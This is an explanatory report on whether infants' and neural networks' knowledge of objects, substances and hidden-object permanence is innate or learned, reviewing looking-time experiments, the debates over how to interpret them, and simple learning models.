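# Innate and learned categories of object and substance in infants and machines

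## The meaning of innate, learned, object and substance

Adults divide the physical world into objects, such as cups, and substances, such as water. Developmental psychologists study how infants come to make this distinction, and since the 1990s researchers have studied the same question in neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. If an adult watches someone slide a cup of water behind a screen, the adult expects to find one cup and about as much water as before when the screen is removed. Adults can count cups directly, but they can count water only in units such as cupfuls. Water also remains water when it is divided, unlike a cup, which is no longer a cup once it is broken in half.

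An infant might begin life with these expectations or learn them by watching cups and water. Researchers have long disagreed about which is true, partly because they dispute the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "innate".

### Objects and substances

An object is a bounded, cohesive, countable thing. "Bounded" means that it has its own edges, and "cohesive" means that its parts stay together when it moves, as a cup's do when someone lifts it by the handle. The term "object" excludes numbers and events, as it does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*. A substance is stuff that has no shape of its own, and any portion of it is the same stuff.

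Philosophers usually distinguish objects from substances by counting and dividing. One can count cakes but not cake, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions*, and when a child flattens her sandcastle there is one fewer thing but no less sand. Rips and Hespos (2015) point out in *Divisions of the Physical World* that part of some wood is still wood, while part of a chair is not a chair. The chair may consist of a single chunk of wood, so one piece of matter can fall under both concepts.

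A substance can also be solid, like wood. Psychologists use a separate word, "nonsolid", for the physical condition of water or sand. Nonsolids take the shape of their containers, so their shape doesn't help identify them, as *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* explains for oatmeal and applesauce.

Psychologists add expectations about how objects behave. Continuity is the expectation that objects move on connected paths, and solidity is the expectation that two objects cannot occupy the same place. *Physics for infants* (Hespos and vanMarle, 2012) reviews what infants know about continuity, solidity and cohesion. Object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight, follows from continuity. Water also continues to exist behind a screen, but it lacks cohesion.

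These definitions are hard to apply to some ordinary things. An ice cube meets every criterion for an object until it melts. If two ice cubes melt in a dish, they form one puddle with the same amount of water, but there are no longer two things to count. An observer who could track only objects would have to conclude that two things had ceased to exist, while one who could track only substance would never have noticed that there were two.

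A heap of sand has an outline and can be counted, but it spreads when pushed, so it isn't cohesive. Each grain is an object, however, so whether sand is a substance or a collection of objects depends on the scale at which someone tracks it. *Are You a Closet Dualist* summarises research showing that young infants can keep count of solid, bounded objects but not of sand, which suggests that they need more than an outline to keep count of something.

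Clay is harder to classify. A lump of clay is an object because it is bounded and cohesive, moves as a whole and can be counted with other lumps. But pressing it flat loses no clay, and pulling it in two leaves clay in both pieces. If a sculptor models it into a figure and then squashes the figure, the figure is gone but the clay remains. It makes sense, then, to treat "object" and "substance" as two ways of following matter through change, with different rules for what survives. The dividing test is also weaker than it seemed, since breaking a stone in half leaves two stones. For stones and clay, we have to identify objects mainly by their cohesion and boundaries.

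*Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* raises the possibility that the distinction between objects and substances rests on a broader one between individuals and non-individuals that would also cover events.

### What "innate" can mean

Four senses of "innate" matter most in the study of infants: present at birth, not learned, unchangeable by contrary experience, and typical of the species. People easily shift from one sense to another, which leads to bad arguments.

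*Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) notes that the human smile appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week after birth and that social life then modifies it a great deal. The smile is therefore typical of the species, but neither present at birth nor fixed. The paper's other example is the belief that water exists as a liquid. Practically every child comes to hold this belief, and the only way to prevent it would be to raise the child somewhere without liquid water, yet children learn it by handling water. Universality is therefore a poor sign of innateness, and so is presence at birth, because babies do some learning in the womb.

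Mameli and Bateson examined 26 candidate definitions of "innate" and found eight with no obvious flaw. These eight name different properties, and whether a trait with one of them tends to have the others is an empirical question. Scientists seem to forget this nearly as often as other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes questionnaires in which lay people tended to call a bird's song innate if it was fixed, typical of the species, or useful to the bird, even when the other features were missing. Scientists answered similarly, though few were sampled.

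*Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* describes the ability to keep a hidden object in mind as "not innate" because infants acquire it at around five months. That follows only if "innate" means present at birth. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke uses the word to mean "not learned", and in *Innateness, learning and the development of object representation* (1999) she gives the example of fingers and toes. A fertilised egg has none, but no child learns to have them by looking at other people's. An ability could likewise appear at five months through growth rather than learning.

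From here on, this report uses "innate" in Spelke's sense, for anything a system has without learning it from experience of the things it concerns. "Learned" means that such experience shaped it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. For example, mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, although the two kinds of call differ in many ways. Mameli and Bateson conclude that this experience neither instructs the duckling nor merely supports its growth. Researchers can still test whether something is innate in Spelke's sense, by checking whether a newborn animal responds correctly the first time it sees anything hidden, or whether different surroundings produce different knowledge.

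### Nativists, empiricists and three places for innate structure

In *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998), Spelke arranges theories along a spectrum according to how much the ability to represent objects depends on encounters with them. At the empiricist end, these encounters wholly shape the ability, so children learn by exploring that things have edges and persist. At the nativist end, the ability develops entirely independently of such encounters. Spelke judged positions in between more plausible than either extreme, although she is a leading proponent of core knowledge, the hypothesis that humans and other animals have evolved, early-developing systems for representing objects and a few other domains.

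Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, asked a different question: if something is innate, where in the brain is it? They worked with connectionist models, the small neural networks of the period, and distinguished innate representations, innate architecture and innate timing. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, gives examples of each in brains and in networks:

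| Innate constraint on | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The particular synapses between neurons | Connection strengths that a designer sets before training |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers of cortex, pathways between regions | The learning rule, the number of layers, separate modules |
| Timing | Waves of synaptic growth and pruning | The order in which examples arrive, or a learning rate that changes |

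An infant's ability to represent the cup behind the screen could depend on innate representations, architecture or timing. With innate representations, the infant's brain would already contain connections that stand for a persisting object. With innate architecture, it might have circuits in which activity lasts for a few seconds after any stimulus, and the infant would have to learn the rest from experience. Timing might matter if early vision were so blurred that the infant could see only large moving shapes, and so began with the easiest cases.

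Elman and colleagues thought innate representations were very unlikely in the human cortex. When experimenters transplanted fetal cortex from one area to another in animals, or redirected visual input to auditory cortex, the tissue took on properties suited to its new input. Elman also cites an estimate that a full description of the adult body takes about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, whereas the genome holds about 10⁹. A genome that small can't list every connection, but it could still contain a short set of instructions that reliably produces a particular circuit. Elman himself mentions a worm with 959 body cells whose wiring is virtually identical between genetic twins.

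Spelke lists *Rethinking Innateness* among works that favour the radically empiricist end of her spectrum, but Elman and colleagues insist that they are not empiricists. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Elman and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for particular patterns of connections, so they would say that an infant whose architecture made object permanence almost inevitable still has no innate knowledge of objects. Spelke asks whether encounters with objects shaped the ability. A network with a carefully chosen architecture and random initial connections therefore has plenty of innate structure by their account, but may still sit near the empiricist end of her spectrum, because all its knowledge of cups came from encounters with cups. Spelke also objects to their reasoning. She thinks they take evidence that knowledge is not preformed as evidence that it is learned,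 which ignores the possibility that it develops through growth.

### Why every learner starts with something

Nativists and empiricists agree that learners start with some inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. A learner without one could not generalise.

Suppose a cup has come back from behind every screen so far. This fits the rule that objects persist when hidden, but it fits equally well the rule that they persist only behind wooden screens, or only for less than a minute. Now take three new situations: a steel screen, a dark room and an hour's wait. In each, the cup either comes back or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, all consistent with everything seen so far. The cup returns from behind the steel screen in four of the eight, so a learner that gave them all equal weight would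 put the chance of that at one half, the same as before it had seen any cups. Seeing what happens in the dark room would not help either, because the cup would return from behind the steel screen in two of the four remaining combinations.

So the learner needs a bias before it meets new cases. That bias can come from earlier learning, but the earlier learning needed a bias too, so at least one bias must be unlearned. Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, guesses that humans are born with many different learning mechanisms, which would make learning itself partly a product of innate structure. Elman and colleagues say that every connectionist model has some prior constraints. Spelke says that even the most extreme empiricist credits newborns with senses and some means of learning.

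Researchers still disagree about how specific the starting structure is. Some image-recognition networks apply the same feature detectors at every position in a picture, so what they learn about a cup on the left carries over to one on the right. This bias is strong but not specific to cups. A network built with a separate slot for each object in view would start with something much closer to the idea of an object.

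### Learning from prediction error

Many of the networks relevant to this question learn without labeled data, by predicting their next input from the current one. The difference between the predicted and actual input is the prediction error.

A very small network shows how the error does its work. It has to predict whether a cup will be there when a screen comes down, giving 1 for a cup and 0 for an empty stage. It has two inputs: *c*, which is 1 if a cup went behind the screen, and *s*, which is 1 whenever there is a screen. Each input has a connection with a strength, or weight, and the prediction is

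*y* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s*

After each trial, every weight changes by the learning rate × the error × the value of its input. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and both weights start at 0. On the first trial, a cup goes behind the screen. The network predicts 0 and the outcome is 1, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.2. On the second trial, nothing goes behind the screen. The network predicts 0.2 but the stage is empty, so the error is −0.2 and the screen's weight falls to 0.16. The cup's weight doesn't change, because its input was 0. When a cup next goes behind the screen, the prediction is 0.36, closer to the correct value of 1. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, *w*<sub>c</sub> approaches 1 and *w*<sub>s</sub> falls back toward 0. The network has learned that the cup predicts the outcome without being told which input matters.

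Larger networks have layers of units between input and output, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. These networks also lack an input like *c*, which serves as a ready-made memory of the cup. One solution is to feed the network's own earlier activity back in with each new input, so that it can retain some information about the past.

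Elizabeth Bates, one of Elman's co-authors, disputed some psychologists' view that infants need to see contrasting events before they can learn a physical rule. In a 1999 commentary published beside Spelke's, she argued that anything that can predict provides its own contrast, because each failed prediction is evidence against whatever produced it. She estimated that a three-month-old has been awake for about 900 hours, or 54,000 minutes, and said that networks of 40 units can learn a great deal in that many trials.

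That means learning could explain the ability at three months, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way. Spelke gives the example of grasping. An infant could perhaps learn to grasp whatever touches its palm, but newborns who have never encountered a graspable object already do it. The question is much easier to settle for a network, because a researcher can retrain it on different data and see whether the ability disappears, which nobody can do with a child.

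### The violation-of-expectation method

Three-month-old infants cannot describe what they expect and do not yet reach for things, so researchers measure how long the infants look. A violation-of-expectation test compares how long they look at a possible event and at an impossible one.

For the cup, an infant might sit on a parent's lap in front of a small stage and watch one event repeatedly, such as a screen rising and falling with nothing behind it. The infant gradually looks for less time, a decline called habituation. Researchers commonly stop when looking time over three trials in a row has dropped to half of what it was over the first three. Some instead give every infant a fixed number of trials.

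The infants then see two test events. In both, a cup stands on the stage and the screen rises to cover it. The screen then falls, revealing the cup in the possible event and an empty stage in the impossible one, where an assistant has taken the cup out through a hidden door. Half the infants see the possible event first and half the impossible one, so that tiredness doesn't favour either.

Experimenters measure the time from the infant's first look at the outcome until the infant looks away for a set period, often two seconds. Ideally the person timing the looks cannot see the stage. If infants on average look longer at the empty stage, researchers usually conclude that they expected a cup. But the infants might just find one outcome more interesting than the other, or more familiar after the earlier trials with an empty stage, so careful experimenters also show other infants the same two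 outcomes without the hiding. The difference in looking time counts as evidence only if it is larger than the difference in this second group. Even then, psychologists dispute how much expectation one can infer from a longer look.

The same design can also test a network that predicts video. The researcher shows it two clips that match until the screen falls, and from then on records its prediction error instead of looking time. The network needs no habituation and doesn't get tired, and the researcher can freeze its weights so that it learns nothing during the test. The pictures themselves could still affect the result, though, because a patterned cup is harder to predict, pixel by pixel, than a bare stage. A network could therefore show a larger error for the possible event without having any expectation about hidden cups.

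## What young infants expect of hidden objects

Adults keep track of hidden objects using several abilities together, and rarely notice that they are different. An infant who sees a cup disappear behind a screen might only have followed the cup with its eyes while it was visible. The infant might also expect the cup to go on existing out of sight, which is called object permanence. If a cup then comes out on the other side, the infant might take it for the same cup, and might know that it is a cup rather than a toy duck.

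In *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, Meltzoff and Moore (1998) use a can of Coke to illustrate sameness. Many cans look alike, so to know which one is yours you have to keep track of where it has been. They also distinguish permanence from memory, because an infant could remember a cup that has disappeared without supposing that it still exists, as an adult can remember a soap bubble that has burst.

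When a moving toy passes behind a screen, four- and five-month-olds often look to the far edge before it comes out. They may be thinking of a toy travelling behind the screen, or they may only be extending the path they saw. Meltzoff and Moore point out that the infant would look at the same place in either case. This simple test therefore can't show which the infant is doing.

### Piaget's search tasks

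The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the field for much of the twentieth century, observed whether infants would search for hidden objects. When someone covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants under about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that a young infant does not think of the toy as existing while it is out of sight.

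Piaget knew that younger infants do things that look like object permanence. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) lists some of his observations. In the first month, infants sometimes look away from an object and then back at it, and from about four months they reach for something they have dropped out of sight. Piaget thought that these infants were only repeating or extending an action that had produced the object before. His evidence was that when the action failed, they tried nothing else. An older infant who loses a ball behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or grope behind it, which makes more sense if the infant thinks the ball is in a particular place.

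Infants who have begun to search for hidden objects still make the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it under box B while the baby watches. Babies of ten months or younger typically look under A again, but by 12 months most don't. Piaget took the error as a sign that, to babies, the toy's existence still depended on what they had done to find it.

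But the baby might know where the toy is and still repeat a practised reach. The psychologists Linda Smith and Esther Thelen found that ten-month-olds searched correctly if they stood up for the B trial instead of sitting. Standing up doesn't change what a baby understands about objects, so something other than a lack of understanding must cause at least part of the error.

### The rotating screen and the rolling ball

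Lifting a cloth to get a toy takes two coordinated actions. Piaget had found that infants begin to combine actions this way at about nine months, which is also when they begin to search for hidden objects. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore wanted a test that required no reaching. They tested 21 infants who were on average five months and 12 days old.

Each infant first watched a wooden screen on the floor of a stage swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infant had habituated, the experimenters stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, before returning to reveal the box in its original place. The box was out of sight for about ten seconds of each 12-second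 cycle. The experimenters produced the illusion with a one-way mirror and two stages, identical except that one had no box, by switching the lights from one stage to the other.

The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. An infant who forgot the box would have seen only a moving screen, and should have looked longer at the possible event because its shorter movement was new, while the 180-degree movement was already familiar. To check whether a full swing is simply more interesting, the experimenters showed other infants the same movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants did not look longer at the full swing.

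An infant will find the impossible event odd only if it expects both that the box is still there (permanence) and that one solid thing can't pass through another (solidity). Passing the test is therefore evidence of both expectations, but an infant who fails might lack only one.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. According to Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, the 4.5-month-olds gave the same result, but at 3.5 months only those who had habituated quickly did.

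Spelke, Breinlinger, Macomber and Jacobson (1992) reported success with still younger infants, aged 2.5 months. In the experiment, as Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe it, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. The experimenters then lifted the screen to show the ball either resting against the near side of the wall or on the far side, as though it had gone through. Infants looked significantly longer when it was on the far side. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, later found that infants of six and ten months also expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path.

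The layout of the stage can change the result. In a similar test from 1991, 4.5-month-old girls looked longer when an object seemed to roll through an obstacle, but boys of the same age did not. Margoni and colleagues attribute the difference to depth perception, which matures more slowly in boys and left them unable to tell whether the obstacle stood in the object's way. The layout with the ball and wall avoided this problem, and both sexes succeeded at 2.5 months.

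### One object or two

The ball and the screen test whether infants expect an object to persist, but not whether they can tell how many objects are out of sight. *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) describes an experiment by Spelke and Kestenbaum in which four-month-olds watched two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the left side of the left screen and went back, then an identical one came out from the right side of the right screen and went back. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two objects. When the experimenters removed the screens, infants looked longer if there was only one object, although they otherwise preferred to look at two. If an object did cross the gap, they had no reliable expectation of one or two, which is reasonable because a second object could have been there all along.

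Xu and Carey repeated this test with 24 ten-month-olds, using toy ducks and foam balls, and the infants again used the objects' paths to work out that there were two. In a second test, with a single screen, one kind of object, such as a toy rabbit, came out on one side and went back, and then a different kind, such as a cup, came out on the other side. An adult would infer that two objects were behind the screen, but the ten-month-olds did not. They looked no longer than they otherwise would have when only one was revealed. Infants succeeded on this test by 12 months.

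Ten-month-olds may still be able to tell a rabbit from a cup, and may notice the change without concluding that there is a second object. An infant who doesn't know that rabbits don't turn into cups has no reason to rule out a single object that changed its appearance. Xu and Carey suggested that infants begin with a general concept of a bounded physical object, which they track by its location and path. Only later do they acquire concepts such as "cup" and "dog", which they can use to judge what changes an object can undergo and still be the same object.

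Meltzoff and Moore think that infants' tracking of objects by their paths could explain the early looking results without a grasp of object permanence. An infant could expect to meet the same object further along its path, and be puzzled if that expectation failed, without thinking that the object existed in between. The rotating screen is harder to explain this way. The box comes back in the same place in both events, so there is no reason to doubt that it is the same box. The events differ in what the screen does while the box is hidden, and an infant who did not think the box was behind the screen would have no reason to expect the screen to stop.

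### Looking months before searching

If looking times are a good guide, infants take account of hidden objects about half a year before they lift a cloth to find one. *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, by Shinskey and Munakata, adds an intermediate step, reaching for objects in the dark.

| What infants do | Age at which researchers report it |
|---|---|
| Look longer when a ball seems to have rolled through a wall | 2.5 months |
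| Look longer when a screen seems to swing through a box | 3.5 to 5.5 months |
| Reach for an object after the lights go out | 5 to 7 months |
| Remove a cover to get at an object | 8 to 10 months |
| Infer two objects from two kinds | 12 months |

Part of the gap arises because very young infants do not yet reach for anything. The rest might come from a lack of means-end skill, the ability to do one thing in order to do another. Infants may know that the toy is under the cloth but be unable to plan the two steps needed to get it. Searching in the dark is a good test of this, because darkness hides a toy without putting anything in the way. Infants search in the dark at a younger age than they search under covers, so a lack of means-end skill probably accounts for some of the delay.

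Shinskey and Munakata gave 24 seven-month-olds clay objects to reach for, some in the light and some in the dark. Parents held the infants' hands until a second after the lights went out, so the infants could not just be finishing a movement begun in the light, as Piaget's followers might have objected. The infants reached for new objects on 88% of trials when they could see them, but on only 20% in the dark. The movement was the same in both cases, so the difficulty of reaching doesn't account for all of the difference.

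Shinskey and Munakata's own explanation is that infants' representations of hidden objects start out weak and get stronger with experience. A weak representation might be enough to make an infant look longer, a stronger one enough to make it reach in the dark, and a stronger one still enough to make it deal with a cover. This explanation makes an unusual prediction. Infants usually prefer new things, but they should have stronger representations of familiar ones, so when they can't see the objects their preference should reverse. To test it, the experimenters first let each infant reach for one object again and again, until it lost interest. The results were as predicted:

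| Share of trials on which infants reached | New objects | Familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| In the light | 88% | 39% |
| In the dark | 20% | 32% |

Reaching for the familiar object in the dark also more than doubled over only four trials. A lack of means-end skill can't easily explain this, because the familiar object was no easier to reach than a new one.

The experiment leaves other explanations open. Infants could fully understand permanence but remember new objects less well, or holding a new object in mind might take so much effort that little is left for reaching. Some evidence also suggests that early memories are fairly robust, since five-month-olds have passed a looking test after a delay of three or four minutes. Defenders of weak representations can answer that a memory may last for minutes and still be too weak to guide reaching. That may be right, but the explanation is hard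 to test unless someone specifies how strong a representation must be for each task. Munakata and three colleagues had already used neural networks in 1997 to model how representations strengthen with experience.

### Whether longer looking shows an expectation

There would be no gap to explain if infants looked longer at impossible events for reasons unrelated to the hidden object. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) argued that this happens with the rotating screen. Infants often prefer to keep looking at something familiar, rather than at something new, if they have not finished taking it in. The screen's full swing was both the impossible movement and the familiar one, so infants might have looked longer at it because they were still taking it in.

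Bogartz and colleagues put the argument in algebra. Let *L* be an infant's general level of looking and *P* the effect of seeing something impossible. Let *S* be the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, and *B* the effect of a change in whether there is a box. Each effect adds to looking time when it applies and subtracts from it when it doesn't. *S* is positive if the infant prefers the new movement and negative if it prefers the familiar one. After habituation to the full swing with no box, the predicted looking times are:

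Impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*

Possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

Difference: 2(*P* − *S*)

Longer looking at the impossible event could therefore come from a positive *P*, as Baillargeon and colleagues believed, or from a negative *S*, which would require no knowledge of hidden boxes. Habituating some infants to the possible event instead can separate these two explanations. For these infants the full swing is the new movement, and the difference becomes 2(*P* + *S*). If *S* is about the same in both groups, averaging the two differences leaves 2*P*.

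Bogartz and colleagues used this design to test 36 infants of about 5.5 months. They habituated 12 to the full swing alone, 12 to the possible event and 12 to the impossible one. They concluded that how long the infants looked depended on familiarity and novelty, not on whether the event was impossible. In a second experiment, they showed 52 infants either three or seven trials of a moving screen before the test. Infants who had seen only three trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as expected if they were still taking it in.

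Margoni and colleagues, who include the designer of the original experiment, reply that infants who preferred the familiar swing should also have preferred it when the box stood to one side, but they did not. They also argue that the 3.5-month-olds who failed to habituate should have shown the strongest preference for the familiar swing, because they had the most left to take in. Those infants looked equally at both events, while the quick habituators looked longer at the impossible one. In some later experiments, infants saw only test events, so they had no chance to develop a preference beforehand.

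These replies give strong reasons to doubt that familiarity explains the original result, but they do not explain why Bogartz and colleagues got a different one. The reason may be that they showed each infant four different test events, since Margoni and colleagues warn that more than two can confuse infants. This explanation is reasonable, but it is easy to find a reason for a failure afterwards, and only an experiment that varied the number of test events could confirm it.

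The psychologist Marshall Haith objected more broadly that infants shown a strange event might feel only a vague unease, with no idea what was wrong, and that researchers could never rule out every simple explanation of longer looking. An experiment with toy rabbits by Baillargeon and Graber is a good test of both points. Infants of 5.5 months watched a tall or a short rabbit pass behind a screen with a window high in it. Neither rabbit appeared in the window, though the tall one should have, and infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall.

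Bogartz and colleagues had a simple explanation for this too, that infants might watch only the strip of the screen level with the rabbit's face, and only the tall rabbit's strip contained part of the window. But the experimenters had also shown some infants two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen before the test. These infants did not look longer at the tall rabbit's event, presumably because a second rabbit could explain it. They saw the same test events as the other infants, so neither the strip of window nor a vague unease obviously explains the difference.

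### Pooled evidence and the question of age

Arguments about single experiments can be hard to settle, partly because an experiment with 20 or so infants can easily miss or exaggerate a small effect. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds (about 25%) longer at the unexpected event. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the spread of looking times, was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. There was mixed evidence that weak results had gone unpublished. Two methods of correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17 and 0.23.

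Kunin and colleagues also measured how much longer infants looked at a new but expected event than at the last event before the test. This effect of visual novelty was 0.24, so by the time of the test infants on average preferred new sights, whereas the familiarity explanation assumes they preferred familiar ones. The effect of unexpected events was also no larger in designs like the rotating screen, where the unexpected event looks more familiar than the expected one, though the familiarity explanation implies that it should be. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly to new sights but not to unexpected events, which suggests the two responses have at least partly separate causes.

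The average does not show what happened in any particular experiment, and the 76 studies include neither the original rotating-screen study nor the 1992 work on the ball and wall. Many of the studies tested what infants expect agents to do, but the effect in those was not detectably different from the effect in studies of objects.

Other measures give less consistent results. Pupils should widen in surprise, but Tünte, Köster and Hoehl, in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, found no difference in pupil size between expected and unexpected events in 21 infants aged nine to ten months. The sample was small, and pupil size may be a poorer measure. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults as they watched events designed for infants. Early visual areas responded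 equally to expected and unexpected events, while regions involved in directing attention responded more to the unexpected ones. For adults, then, the difference between the events is not purely visual, though infants might process them differently.

There is good evidence that by about five months, infants' looking is affected by objects they can't see. Experiments with different kinds of events support this, and the pooled data give little support to the main rival explanation. Piaget's estimate of nine months is therefore too late for the first sensitivity to hidden objects, though it is still a fair estimate of when infants start to remove covers. The evidence for this sensitivity at 2.5 months is weaker, because it comes from fewer experiments and the pooled studies included no infants younger than three months.

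It is also unclear how much a five-month-old understands. The infant might think of the box as a lasting thing in a definite place, or might have only a fragile representation that affects looking long before it can guide a search. Abilities with hidden objects also do not appear all at once. Ten-month-olds still failed to use the objects' kinds to tell that there were two. Wang and Kibbe (2024) combined 22 experiments on 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months and found strong support for a sharp limit on how many objects infants can represent, and moderate support for success with fewer than four.

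## The argument that object knowledge is innate

Infants respond to hidden objects months before they lift a cloth to find one. Spelke and fellow psychologists Susan Carey and Renée Baillargeon attribute this to core knowledge. They think infants expect objects to obey the principles of cohesion, continuity and solidity without having to learn them.

They add a fourth principle, contact, under which one inanimate object affects another's motion only by touching it. A cup behind a screen should therefore stay put unless something pushes or pulls it. Unlike cohesion and continuity, contact concerns how objects affect one another. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* gives the example of a ball in a cup, which moves when the cup moves, while a ball behind the cup probably stays where it is.

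Core knowledge is innate and automatic, like perception, but concerned with abstract properties, like thought, according to *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 introducing the Chinese edition of Spelke's book *What Babies Know*. In 1998 Spelke still listed Baillargeon's work among radically empiricist theories, but by 2008 Baillargeon was defending an innate "principle of persistence".

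Their best-known argument starts from how early infants succeed:

1. Infants expect hidden objects to persist within a few months of birth.
2. By that age, they have not had experience that could have taught them this.
3. Whatever experience did not teach them is innate.

If these premises are true, the expectation is innate, as long as "experience" means the same thing throughout.

There is good evidence, including the rotating-screen experiment by Baillargeon and colleagues, that infants expect hidden objects to persist from an early age. Other measures give less support. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found pupil responses to unexpected outcomes at 18 months, but none at ten. Munakata and three colleagues trained infants to get a toy by pulling a blanket or pressing a button. The infants did this more often when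 there was a toy behind a transparent screen than when there was none, but a toy behind an opaque screen made no difference. Spelke and colleagues had already called such search failures a radical challenge to core knowledge. Spelke later answered that infants may represent hidden objects at every age, but that a visible screen competes with the hidden toy for their attention.

### How much an infant has seen by four months

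It is harder to defend the claim that infants have had too little experience. Suppose an infant is awake for eight hours a day in its first two months and for ten hours a day in the next two. These are round guesses, but by four months they give

(61 × 8) + (61 × 10) = 488 + 610 = 1,098 hours.

The figure for the first two months agrees with the "several hundred hours" of visual exposure that Johnson (2010) gives for that age in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World*. Bates's estimate of 900 hours by three months is somewhat higher. Halving the total to allow for time spent crying, feeding or half asleep leaves about 550 hours, or 33,000 minutes. If one thing passes behind another only once a minute, the infant has seen this happen 33,000 times. Even at 2.5 months, the youngest age at which infants have passed the ball-and-wall test, the same assumptions give about 19,000 occasions.

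Whether that is enough depends on the learner. An infant's early vision is blurred, and nobody knows how many examples an infant brain needs. But lack of time is not a strong reason to rule out learning. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are mobile soon after birth, similarly concludes that infants' abilities at a few months could come from fast early learning or from unlearned capacities.

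Some nativists have a different reason for thinking that object permanence cannot be learned. On their view, which Bates disputed, infants can learn physical rules only from contrasting events, and no infant ever sees an object go out of existence. Johnson traces this view to Baillargeon's work in 1994 and thinks it unrealistic that infants can learn about objects in only one way.

### The partly hidden rod

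If newborns already had an ability, there would be no dispute about whether they had had time to learn it. Newborns cannot search for hidden objects, but they tend to look longer at things that are new to them, and researchers have used this to study how they perceive a partly hidden object.

Philip Kellman and Spelke designed the test in 1983. An infant watches a rod move from side to side behind a box that covers all but the rod's two ends. Once the infant has habituated, the experimenters remove the box and show either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. An infant who took the ends for parts of one rod should find the pieces new and look at them longer, while one who saw two separate things should look longer at the whole rod.

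| Age | Looks longer at | What the infant probably saw behind the box |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | The whole rod | Two things |
| 2 months | Neither | Unclear |
| 4 months | The two pieces | One rod |

Four-month-olds rely heavily on movement. They see one rod when both ends move together, and aligning the ends helps. If the rod is stationary, matching the ends in colour and texture makes no difference. This is roughly what we would expect if cohesion guided them, because cohesion is about what stays together in motion. But newborns also saw the ends move together and apparently did not suppose that anything joined them.

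The rod is never completely out of sight, so this does not test object permanence. Still, it would be odd for a newborn to believe that a whole cup exists behind a screen but not that the hidden middle of a rod exists.

Spelke replies that newborns may have the ability but be unable to use it because they see motion poorly. Some evidence from two-month-olds supports this. When Johnson and Richard Aslin made the box shorter or cut gaps in it, so that more of the rod showed, two-month-olds looked longer at the two pieces, as four-month-olds do. With the same kind of help, newborns still looked longer at the whole rod. However, *Perceptual completion in newborn human infants* (Valenza, Leo, Gava and Simion, 2006) reported that newborns did see one object if it jumped between positions instead of gliding. The evidence from newborns is therefore mixed, and a small change in the display seems enough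 to reverse the result.

### Johnson's case for gradual learning

Johnson interprets the change between birth and four months as learning. His account is constructivist: infants build their knowledge of objects from simpler abilities, partly through their own actions. Newborns can detect edges, follow movement and recognise a pattern they saw shortly before. Johnson argues that infants start with these abilities and learn that one thing can hide another.

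He found a similar progression for a ball that rolls behind a box and comes out the other side. Six-month-olds treat this as one continuous path, but four-month-olds treat it as two separate paths unless the box is only slightly wider than the ball. The narrower box doesn't seem to help two-month-olds. Infants therefore seem to expect the path to continue across short gaps before they expect it to continue across long ones, which looks more like a skill that improves than a principle they either have or lack.

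Johnson, Amso and Slemmer (2003) tried to teach infants to expect a ball that went behind a box to come out the other side. They tracked the infants' eyes to see whether they looked to the far side before the ball came out. Four-month-olds did so no more often than infants for whom the ball came out on a random side, so their correct glances were probably luck. They did not improve after watching the ball go behind the box repeatedly. Another group of four-month-olds first watched the ball for four trials, about two minutes, with no box in the way. They then looked ahead reliably more often, even if the ball had moved up and down in training and moved sideways in the test.

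In a later experiment the benefit was gone after half an hour, but a single reminder trial brought it back. A single trial without the earlier training had no effect, so some effect of that training must have lasted through the half hour.

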